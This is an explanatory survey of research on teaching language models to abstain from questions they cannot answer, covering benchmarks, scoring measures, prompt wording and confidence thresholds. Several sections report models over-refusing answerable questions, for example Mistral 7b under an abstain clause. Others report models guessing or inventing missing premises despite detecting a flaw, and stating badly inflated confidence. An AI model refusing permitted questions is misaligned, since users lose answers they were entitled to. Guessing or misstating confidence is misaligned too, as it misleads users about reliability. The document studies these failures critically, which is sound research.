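# Prompting and parameter-efficient tuning for teaching language models to recognise what they cannot answer

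## What a language model cannot answer, and how declining is scored

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer a question because the answer is unknown or because the available information doesn't determine it. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another, and it can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not it has the facts. Researchers have worked on two remedies that need little computation. One is to word the prompt so that the model declines or states its confidence. The other is to train a small number of added parameters while the model's original weights stay frozen. To evaluate either remedy, researchers need some agreement on which questions a model should decline and how to score it when it does.

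In a school arithmetic problem, John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and he spends 3 or 5 dollars a week. How long will the money last? A model that replies "8 weeks" has correctly divided 24 by 3 but ignored the other spending rate. At 5 dollars a week, the money runs out during the fifth week. A good reply would point out that the problem does not have a single answer.

The problem comes from SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,858 candidates for the unanswerable set from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each candidate independently, and only those that all three called unanswerable were kept. The researchers sorted a random 100 of these by hand. Of that sample, 27% concerned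 personal preference, 25% matters without scientific consensus, 23% philosophy and 15% speculation about the future. The other 10% were problems like John's, with too many free variables.

### Unanswerable and unknown questions

In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) say a model may have reason to decline because of the question, its own knowledge or human values. In their scheme, a system designer supplies a score between 0 and 1 for each: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its proposed answer, and how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system declines if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For other combinations of scores, the designer picks a rule, such as a weighted average or a cut-off. The human-values score covers safety refusals, where a model could answer but should not, which are a separate subject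 with its own literature.

Most of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware have no known answer. Other questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise. Someone who asks in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize needs to hear that she won two. Others lack context, as when a user supplies a document and asks about something it does not mention. Wen and colleagues list several datasets of this sort. SQuAD2 pairs questions with irrelevant passages, and MuSiQue includes questions whose supporting paragraphs its makers removed. Yin and colleagues avoided such questions because supplying the missing text makes them answerable.

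These questions are all unanswerable, meaning no model could answer them from what it has been given. Annotators can therefore label them once for all models.

Questions about events after a model's training have answers, so they count as unknown rather than unanswerable. A dataset builder can label them by comparing dates, without running any model. ElectionQA23, on elections held in 2023, and PUQA, on scientific papers from that year, both use this method. These labels go out of date, since a model trained in 2026 may well have the 2023 results. A model's official cutoff is also an unreliable guide to what it will say. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey from 2024, cites evidence that Meta's LLaMA2 tended to answer with facts from around 2019, although its training data ran to 2022.

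The hardest questions to label are those about facts that one particular model never learned, such as the birthplace of a minor footballer. The fact may have appeared often enough in training for a large model to reproduce it, but not for a small one. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally distinguishes what a particular model does not know from what humans do not know either, using the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express a given piece of knowledge. If the set is empty, humans do not know it, and the survey calls it model-agnostic unknown knowledge. If the set is not empty but the model gives the correct answer a probability below some threshold for every pair, the knowledge is model-specific unknown.

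Annotators cannot judge the second condition from the question alone, so someone has to put the question to the model, usually several times, check the answers against a reference, and repeat this for each model. The label is still an estimate, because a model may answer correctly under one phrasing and wrongly under another, and nobody can try every phrasing.

SelfAware omits this step. Its answerable questions come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and Yin and colleagues reasoned that models should know the answers because they train on Wikipedia, which contains them. Yet GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, answered only 42.64% of these questions correctly. On most of the rest, "I don't know" would have been a better reply, but SelfAware would have counted it as a mistake. The dataset therefore tests whether a model recognises unanswerable questions, but it is a poor test of whether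 a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge.

### The outcome table

Scoring first requires deciding what counts as declining. "I don't know" clearly counts, but Wen and colleagues also include replies that reject the question's premise. They also describe partial abstention, in which a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Yin and colleagues automated the decision with a program that compared stretches of each reply with a list of sentences expressing uncertainty. The program counted a reply as uncertain if any similarity score exceeded 0.75. Such a rule can miss a refusal worded differently from the sentences on the list.

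Each labelled reply falls into one cell of the table below, whose layout follows Wen and colleagues. The table uses invented counts for a test of 100 questions.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model should answer | N₁ = 60 | N₂ = 10 | N₃ = 10 |
| Model should decline | none | N₄ = 5 | N₅ = 15 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
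|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) / all questions | 75/100 = 75% |
| Risk | (N₂ + N₄) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) | 15/75 = 20% |
| Abstention precision | N₅ / (N₃ + N₅) | 15/25 = 60% |
| Abstention recall | N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅) | 15/30 = 50% |
| Over-abstention rate | N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) | 10/80 = 12.5% |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Abstention precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. Abstention recall is the share of the questions it should have declined that it did decline.

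Wen and colleagues include N₂ in the denominator of recall, so a wrong answer to an answerable question counts as a missed abstention. This is reasonable, since a model about to be wrong would have done better to abstain. A narrower recall, restricted to the questions labelled for declining, would be 15/20, or 75%, on the same replies. Anyone comparing recall figures from two papers has to check which denominator each one uses.

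Strictly, over-abstention means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly, but N₃ also includes refusals where the model would have been wrong. An evaluator can separate the two by asking again and insisting on an answer. If the model then gets only four of the ten right, it over-abstained four times, and its other six refusals were sound. Labels made for the particular model reduce this problem because they move questions it cannot answer into the lower row before the test. They also create a small problem, because the lower row has no cell for a lucky guess.

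Papers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 55% in the example. In 2023, Yin and colleagues measured F1 for detecting unanswerable questions in SelfAware and reported 75.47% for GPT-4 and 84.93% for people. The human figure is the average of two volunteers who each had half an hour for 100 questions, and GPT-4 was also tested on only 100, so the gap between them is imprecise.

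### Scoring confidence

Some systems give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers that score below a threshold. Two properties of these scores then matter, and they are easy to confuse.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

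AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can be well calibrated but bad at ranking its answers, or the reverse. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Another model might state 95% for every correct answer and 94% for every wrong one. A threshold between the two would remove all its errors, but a user who took the 94% at face value would be badly misled. Ranking matters more for deciding when to decline, provided there are examples on which to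 set the threshold, while calibration matters more for telling a user how far to trust an answer.

### Why a single score misleads

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models to show how little one can learn from a single score. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 correct and 800 wrong. As a share of all questions, the first model has fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer correct ones (4.95% against 72%), so which model scores better depends on which share is measured.

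Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to decline. If the second model answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, it might also reach 99%. Zhang and colleagues explain that any single score over all questions has to give an abstention some value. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers counts it as a correct one, and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers puts it halfway between. A model could lower its share of wrong answers by declining questions at random.

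Their remedy is to compare systems at matched coverage. For a system with an adjustable confidence threshold, risk can be plotted against coverage as a curve, and the area under the curve summarises it (lower is better). A model trained to decline gives only one point on such a graph. A fair test sets the first system's threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then compares their risk.

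At equal coverage, a system can lower its risk only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects six of those errors, gets one question wrong that it used to get right, and declines 20 questions, 15 of which it used to get wrong. Better answering removes a net five errors and declining removes 15, which leaves 20 errors among 80 answers, a risk of 25%. A paper that reports only the fall from 40% to 25% could credit all of it to a new skill at abstaining.

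### How often leading models guess

The most current comparison of commercial models comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Its AA-Omniscience test gives each model 3,000 factual questions in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate differs from both risk and the share of wrong answers above. In effect, it measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. A separate net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts refusals as zero.

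On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the two lowest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. Three weeks later OpenAI released successors that guessed more. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also ranked second among all models in the share of questions it answered correctly, so a model can store many facts and still guess readily.

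The published October figures allow a rough conversion into coverage and risk. The table leaves partial answers aside, and its values are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 90% | 24% |

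Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at the time, declined only about one question in ten. Roughly one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 of Argon's. However, the four models answered very different shares of the questions, so the objection from Zhang and colleagues applies in full. Fable 5.1 might be as reliable as Argon on the half of the questions it was surest of, but these figures are not enough to tell. They do show that several of the strongest models still guess by default on at least half of the questions they cannot answer correctly.

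### Two remedies and what they require

Changing the prompt is easier than tuning the model because it needs no training. An instruction to answer only when sure adds a few tokens to each question, and worked examples of declining add more. This approach works on any model that accepts text, and an operator can undo it by deleting the added text. Asking the model to state its confidence in words also requires only text access. A related score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Reading it directly requires token probabilities, which not every commercial service exposes.

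Parameter-efficient tuning requires more than prompting does. The most common form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix. This takes access to the model's weights, or a provider that will tune the model on request, along with computing time and a training set that marks which questions to decline. For unknown questions, the labels must be made for that particular model. Tuning can also remove the control over the answer rate that a threshold provides. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model trained to decline has a single answer rate, and prompting it to answer more or fewer questions remains difficult. Tuning the model to give better confidence scores, and using a threshold to decide when it declines, keeps the rate adjustable, so a hospital and a quiz app could run the same model with different settings.

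## Instructions and examples that invite a model to decline

A prompt can give a model a fact it never learned only by containing that fact. An instruction to decline when unsure leaves the weights unchanged and changes only the text that the model continues, and therefore the probability of each possible reply. The instruction makes "I don't know", which was already a possible reply, more likely, and its usefulness depends on which questions it does this for.

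Suppose a model declines 5% of the questions it would have answered correctly and 20% of those it would have answered incorrectly. An instruction that multiplies the odds of declining by four on every question raises these shares to about 17% and 50%. The model now gives fewer wrong answers, but it withholds more than three times as many correct ones and is no better at telling the two groups apart. A more useful instruction would raise the 20% without raising the 5%.

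Researchers have tried several forms of prompt, often in combination.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Extra answer option | "E. I don't know / none of the above" |
| Hint that there may be no answer | "Some of these questions cannot be answered." |
| Warning about mistakes | "A wrong answer could do serious harm. If in doubt, decline." |
| Worked examples (few-shot prompting) | A few questions with model replies, some answered and some declined |
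| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) | "If a question is unclear, ask what the user means." |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Work through the problem first, then answer or decline." |

### Warnings and worked examples in Abstain-QA

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these forms. Their dataset, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 from the exam collection MMLU and 1,000 from Pop-QA, which asks for simple facts about named people and works, and wrote 900 on Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that they expected models to know poorly. Every question has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions they swapped the right option for a wrong one, so that declining became the correct reply. In two of the Carnatic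 examples they print, the swap left the same raga (a kind of scale) in the list twice, which hints that neither entry is right.

They tested three wordings. The standard clause only shows the option to decline. The abstain clause warns that a wrong answer could have extreme consequences, and tells the model to decline at "the slightest suspicion" that it does not know or that the right option is missing. The extreme-abstain clause adds emotional pressure by saying the user will be "imprisoned and fined" for building a poor system, and asks for an answer only if the model is "super confident". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) still uses a version of this wording, for questions about images.

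The table shows how three of the six models performed on MMLU without step-by-step reasoning. The share of answerable questions that each model declined is calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Clause | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 26% | 2% | 77% |
| | Abstain | 39% | 3% | 75% |
| | Extreme | 44% | 4% | 76% |
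| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Standard | 2% | 1% | 62% |
| | Abstain | 9% | 5% | 58% |
| | Extreme | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| Mistral 7b | Standard | 19% | 9% | 47% |
| | Abstain | 71% | 57% | 27% |
| | Extreme | 30% | 22% | 45% |

The warnings made GPT-4 Turbo decline more of the unanswerable questions and hardly any more of the answerable ones, although it still picked a wrong option on over half of the unanswerable questions. The abstain clause made Mistral 7b, the smallest model, decline most questions of both kinds, and its correct answers fell from 47% to 27%.

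The extreme clause then undid most of the abstain clause's effect on the two weaker models. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble following the longer, more complicated instruction. That is plausible, but the clauses differ in other ways. "The slightest suspicion" is a lower threshold for declining than "unsure", and the extreme clause used here also includes a paragraph forbidding step-by-step work. The experiment did not vary these features separately.

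How often the model declined depended as much on the subject of the questions as on the wording of the prompt. On Pop-QA, GPT-4 Turbo declined 84% of the unanswerable questions with the standard clause and 98% with the abstain clause. On Carnatic music, it declined 33% and 51%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU even without the abstain clause. It declined 39% of the unanswerable questions instead of 26%, and its correct answers rose from 77% to 81%. Adding the clause raised the share it declined to 59%. A model that works out its own answer first can check whether that answer is among the options, which probably explains part of the gain.

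On Carnatic music, the same request raised the model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 33% to 67%, but also its refusals of answerable ones from 8% to 40%. Correct answers fell by only 8 points, from 48% to 40%, so about three quarters of the added refusals of answerable questions replaced answers that would have been wrong.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also put five worked examples before each MMLU question, for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7b only. GPT-4 Turbo improved slightly. With the standard clause, it declined 34% of the unanswerable questions, up from 26%, and got 80% of the answerable ones right. Mistral 7b declined less often, so they conclude that the examples mostly harmed it. Under the abstain clause, however, the examples made this small model's refusals more selective. Its refusals fell from 71% to 47% on unanswerable questions and from 57% to 17% on answerable ones, which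 widened the gap from 14 points to 30. This is one result on one dataset. An operator who tries it also has to choose how many of the examples should show a refusal, since a model may copy that proportion as well as the rule.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Declining is easier when a multiple-choice question lists it as an option than in ordinary conversation, where no such option is given. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, a broader test with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions, most of them open-ended. They chose 17 of the datasets from a shortlist of 82 and made the other three by deleting the background from maths and science problems. The questions that models should decline have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, lack necessary context, or leave the user's intent unclear.

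A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its classifications matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. Its instructions included the label for whether the question should be declined, which could have biased its classifications towards that label and made the tested models look somewhat better than they were.

The main measure was the narrower kind of recall, which covers only the questions labelled as ones to decline. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of plainly unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, which asks medical questions with the patient's details removed. A single model's scores could vary almost as much. Llama 3.1 8B declined 95% of the questions about recent events, 79% of those with unknown answers and 53% of those with false premises. Size made little difference to the average recall of the Llama 3.1 models,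 which was 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that training for reasoning made them much worse at declining questions they could not answer.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
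| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

The average loss of recall was 24 points. Many failures occurred because models filled in what the question left out. One maths item, stripped of its background, read only "How many bolts in total does it take?" The s1.1 model treated it as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers teaches them to always give an answer, but their direct evidence is modest. When they tested successive training stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, the stage that used such rewards lowered average recall by only one or two points. Something else about how the two reasoning models were made must account for much of the drop.

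Longer reasoning did not help either. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed level or fell. A difference in tasks may explain why step-by-step reasoning helped in Abstain-QA. There, a model could compare its result with a list of options. When a premise is missing, the model has nothing to compare its result with, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent the premise.

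They then tried a long system prompt that instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, to question false assumptions and nonsensical or underspecified requests, and to pick from a list of options only if the question is well specified. The prompt also gives a date for the model's knowledge. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, and precision did not drop significantly, so the prompt did not cause many more needless refusals.

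Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt repairs the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. The gain may also be smaller on kinds of question that the prompt's writers did not foresee, because the prompt describes several of the situations that the benchmark tests. The benchmark's labels are the same for every model, apart from an allowance for training dates. It therefore provides little evidence about unknown questions, whose wording does not reveal that the model cannot answer them.

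### Reasoning models that detect a flaw and answer anyway

The s1.1 transcripts often contained doubts about missing information, followed by a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this behaviour in five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used SUM, a set of maths problems made unsolvable by edits such as deleting a key quantity. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models declined only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they either made up the missing detail or repeated their reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

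Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the flaw by interrupting their reasoning at intervals and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had repeated itself without progress, the model replied "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models. It might partly have been responding to traces of editing, because it was trained on edited problems. Still, both results indicate that the models had information about solvability that often did not reach their final answers.

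Their remedy uses the probe to estimate, after each stretch of reasoning, whether the problem is unsolvable. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reasoning short and inserts a strict instruction to reply "I don't know" if any step relies on missing information. The refusal rate on unsolvable SUM problems rose to 61–78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by at most 2.5 points. On a second, easier set of word problems, the refusal rate rose from 31–82% to 55–93%.

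Most of the benefit came from the inserted instruction. The model that began at 17% reached 61% with the full method, 43% with the instruction but no early stop, and 26% with the early stop alone, which also led to more made-up answers. The original prompt already contained much the same advice, so repeating it at the moment of doubt seems to matter.

The method requires more than prompting. The probe was trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, and it reads activations that providers of closed models do not expose. Liu and colleagues also tried a text-only trigger, which intervenes when the interrupted model outputs "I don't know". It reached 53% on the same model and 42% on another, where the probe reached 74%. It also requires control over the reasoning while it is under way.

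### How wording affects newer models

Whether newer models decline to answer still depends heavily on how the prompt describes that option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 maths questions. They looked mainly at questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three with that option present, so its errors were unlikely to be due to ignorance. When told to abstain if "unsure", Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 32.5% of these questions. When told to abstain if "none of the given choices is correct", it picked a wrong option on 9.1%. The same change in wording reduced GPT-5-mini's rate from 21.5% to 12.8%.

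The likely reason is that "unsure" does not describe a model that is confident in its answer but cannot find it on the list. In one transcript, GPT-5-mini correctly summed a series to 1.58198, found no matching option and chose 1.618 as the closest. Raising the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

With the better wording, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference for some models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on 84% of all the altered questions with it and 18% without it. Kim and Jung did not offer abstention when the right option was present, so their figures do not measure over-abstention, and a model that always abstained would have had a perfect score.

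The wording of the option to decline also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer in difficult clinical cases with one of three ways to decline. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Random choice among the four options would give 25%.

The three phrases are not quite equivalent, although Guo and colleagues treat them as if they were and interpret the decline as an aversion to admitting uncertainty. When the right answer is missing, "none of the above" is a true statement about the list, and a model could accept it while rejecting "I don't know" as a statement about itself. More worryingly, merely adding "I don't know" to the options increased wrong selections. *Second Guess* (2026) uses this kind of instability in small models by asking each question once without an "I don't know" option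 and once with it, and counting any change of answer as a refusal.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight recent models abstained when the correct answer was listed and when a wrong answer replaced it. The 194 questions were drawn from Arctic research and always included the option "I abstain from answering". All models ran at high reasoning effort. The last column below is approximate and derived from the paper's published rates.

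| Model | Declined, answer listed | Declined, answer removed | Correct among answers given, answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 48% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2% | 58% |

The same sentence led one model to decline most questions and another to decline almost none. Removing the right answer raised refusals by only 5 points on average across the eight models, when it should have raised them far more.

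Wilcox and colleagues count every refusal as a false abstention when the correct answer is among the options. That is harsh on Astra, because the models that answered nearly everything were wrong about 40% of the time. Astra refused 63% of these questions. If it would have matched Sol's 58% accuracy when forced to answer, then it withheld a correct answer on roughly 24% of all the questions and avoided a mistake on the other 39%. Its behaviour is harder to defend when the correct answer was removed, because it still answered 26% of the questions, always wrongly, and these must include many that it had got right when the answer was there. The questions are also open to some doubt, since language models wrote and checked them without review by Arctic specialists.

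Text elsewhere in a conversation can have an equally strong effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a claim about the answer to a question, followed by search evidence that did not settle the question. Google's open model Gemma abstained 32 points less often when the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant than when there was no claim. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often when a user insisted on the claim. The user also asked for confirmation, so some of these refusals may mean only that the model could not confirm the claim. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) separates the effect of permitting abstention from that of stating a confidence threshold by offering "I abstain" as a reply both with and without a threshold.

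*Dr. No* (2026) describes prompting as a "coarse global control" for questions about images. An explicit instruction to abstain greatly improved results on one dataset's unanswerable questions, but accuracy on its answerable questions collapsed. This is the uniform shift in the odds described at the start of the section. Mistral 7b showed nearly the same pattern in 2024.

An operator therefore cannot assume that a prompt chosen for one model will suit another, but checking takes little work, even on a closed model. The operator can take a few hundred questions with known answers, alter some to make them unanswerable, run several prompt wordings on the full set, and count the refusals in both groups. This test is too small to rank two similar prompts, but it would easily detect one that makes a model decline 57% of the questions it was meant to answer. The operator has to repeat the test whenever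 the provider replaces the model.

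## Asking for a confidence level and stating the cost of error

Telling a model to answer only when sure does not specify how sure it must be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

A more exact prompt can ask the model for a numerical confidence level, which the operator then compares with a threshold. It can also state how much a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal are worth, and let the model decide whether to answer.

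### Three ways to ask for a number

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, obtained confidence scores from the same models in three ways. In the simplest, Moon waited for the model to answer, then asked in a second message, "How likely is it that your answer is correct?", and requested a percentage from 0 to 100.

To calculate P(True), Moon shows the model the question and the model's own proposed answer in a fresh chat, then asks whether the answer is correct, with A for true and B for false. The score is the probability of the letter for "true" divided by the combined probability of both letters. Since a model may favour one letter whatever it stands for, Moon repeats the question with the letters swapped and averages the two scores. If "true" scores 0.8 as A and 0.6 as B, P(True) is 0.7.

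P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is measured before the model writes an answer. Moon asks the model "Do you know the answer to this question?" and reads the probabilities of yes and no in the same way. This avoids writing an answer that the system may then withhold, but the model has no answer to check. Kadavath and colleagues introduced both scores in 2022, according to Moon, although they got P(IK) from a small trained part added to the model.

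The table compares the scores for the released versions of four small open models.

| Model | Share of stated confidences at 90% or above | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, P(IK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 93% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 84% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 64% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The stated percentages are far too high. When Moon made these models and their earlier versions answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right. The percentages also vary so little that they are of little use for ranking answers. For the second column, Moon therefore averaged all the numbers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities are not available to someone who can see only the model's text. P(True) ranked answers best in three of the four models, and P(IK) ranked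 them best in OLMo 2.

Larger models are also overconfident on hard questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that GPT-4.1 mini stated an average confidence of 91% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert questions, and 92% on the somewhat easier GPQA Diamond. Its expected calibration error was 83 points on HLE and 26 on GPQA Diamond.

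An operator with some labelled questions can correct such scores. Isotonic regression, the method Moon used, estimates how often answers with a given score are right by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises. If answers with a P(True) near 0.95 were right 60% of the time, a new answer with that score gets 0.6. The correction barely changes how the answers rank, but it lets the operator set the threshold as an estimated probability of being right.

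### Why the threshold equals the payment for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the prompt. In the version that Moon tested, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1 given in the prompt.

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being correct. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores t. The expected score from answering is therefore p, so the model should answer when p is greater than t and abstain when p is smaller. A test that counts only correct answers sets t to 0, which makes even a wild guess better than abstaining.

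An equivalent rule penalises wrong answers. Subtracting t from all three payoffs and then dividing them by 1 − t does not change which choice is better. Abstaining now earns (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0, a correct answer earns (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1, and a wrong answer earns (0 − t)/(1 − t), a penalty of t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

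At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that gives four answers, each with a 75% chance of being correct, can expect to gain three points and lose three, for the same total of zero it would get by abstaining. If each answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the model gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per answer, and at 70% it loses an average of 0.2. The conversion from threshold to penalty is easy to get wrong. As Moon points out, the sample instruction in the 2025 preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

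Over a whole test, a model's gain compared with abstaining on every question is coverage × (1 − risk − t) on the original scale. This formula appears in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). At t = 0.75, a model that answers 40% of the questions with a risk of 15% gains 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 points per question. With a risk of 35%, it loses 0.04 points per question and would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

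### How large models respond to thresholds and penalties

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues published a test of this rule on four frontier models in *Nature*. Moon reports that all four abstained more as t rose. They still answered too often. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, every model scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. At t = 0.75, scores ranged from −0.05 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.31 for GPT-5. At t = 0.9, they ranged from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

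In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form with four options, and it got 63.7% right. They recorded the probability of each chosen option, adjusted for calibration, and then asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. The recorded confidence predicted its refusals much better than question difficulty did. Ten extra points of confidence made a refusal about 12 points less likely.

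The refusals were nevertheless poorly chosen. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, only about five points higher than before. If its other answers stayed the same, it had originally got roughly 60% of the declined questions right. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

To get causal evidence, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over declining and on 25 where it did so only weakly. Adding this difference to its activations on new questions reduced refusals from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised them to 66.5%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence. However, their measure of confidence includes the probability of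 the decline option, so the 67% partly reflects the change in refusals itself.

They also told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. GPT-4o declined more often as T rose, but it did not switch from answering to declining at the threshold the instruction specified. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or decline when T was about 1.8 times its confidence minus 98. At 80% confidence, this gives a T of 46, although the instruction required an answer whenever T was below 80. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when T was only 10. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct, which is already above that threshold. The offer of expert advice may have made declining more attractive.

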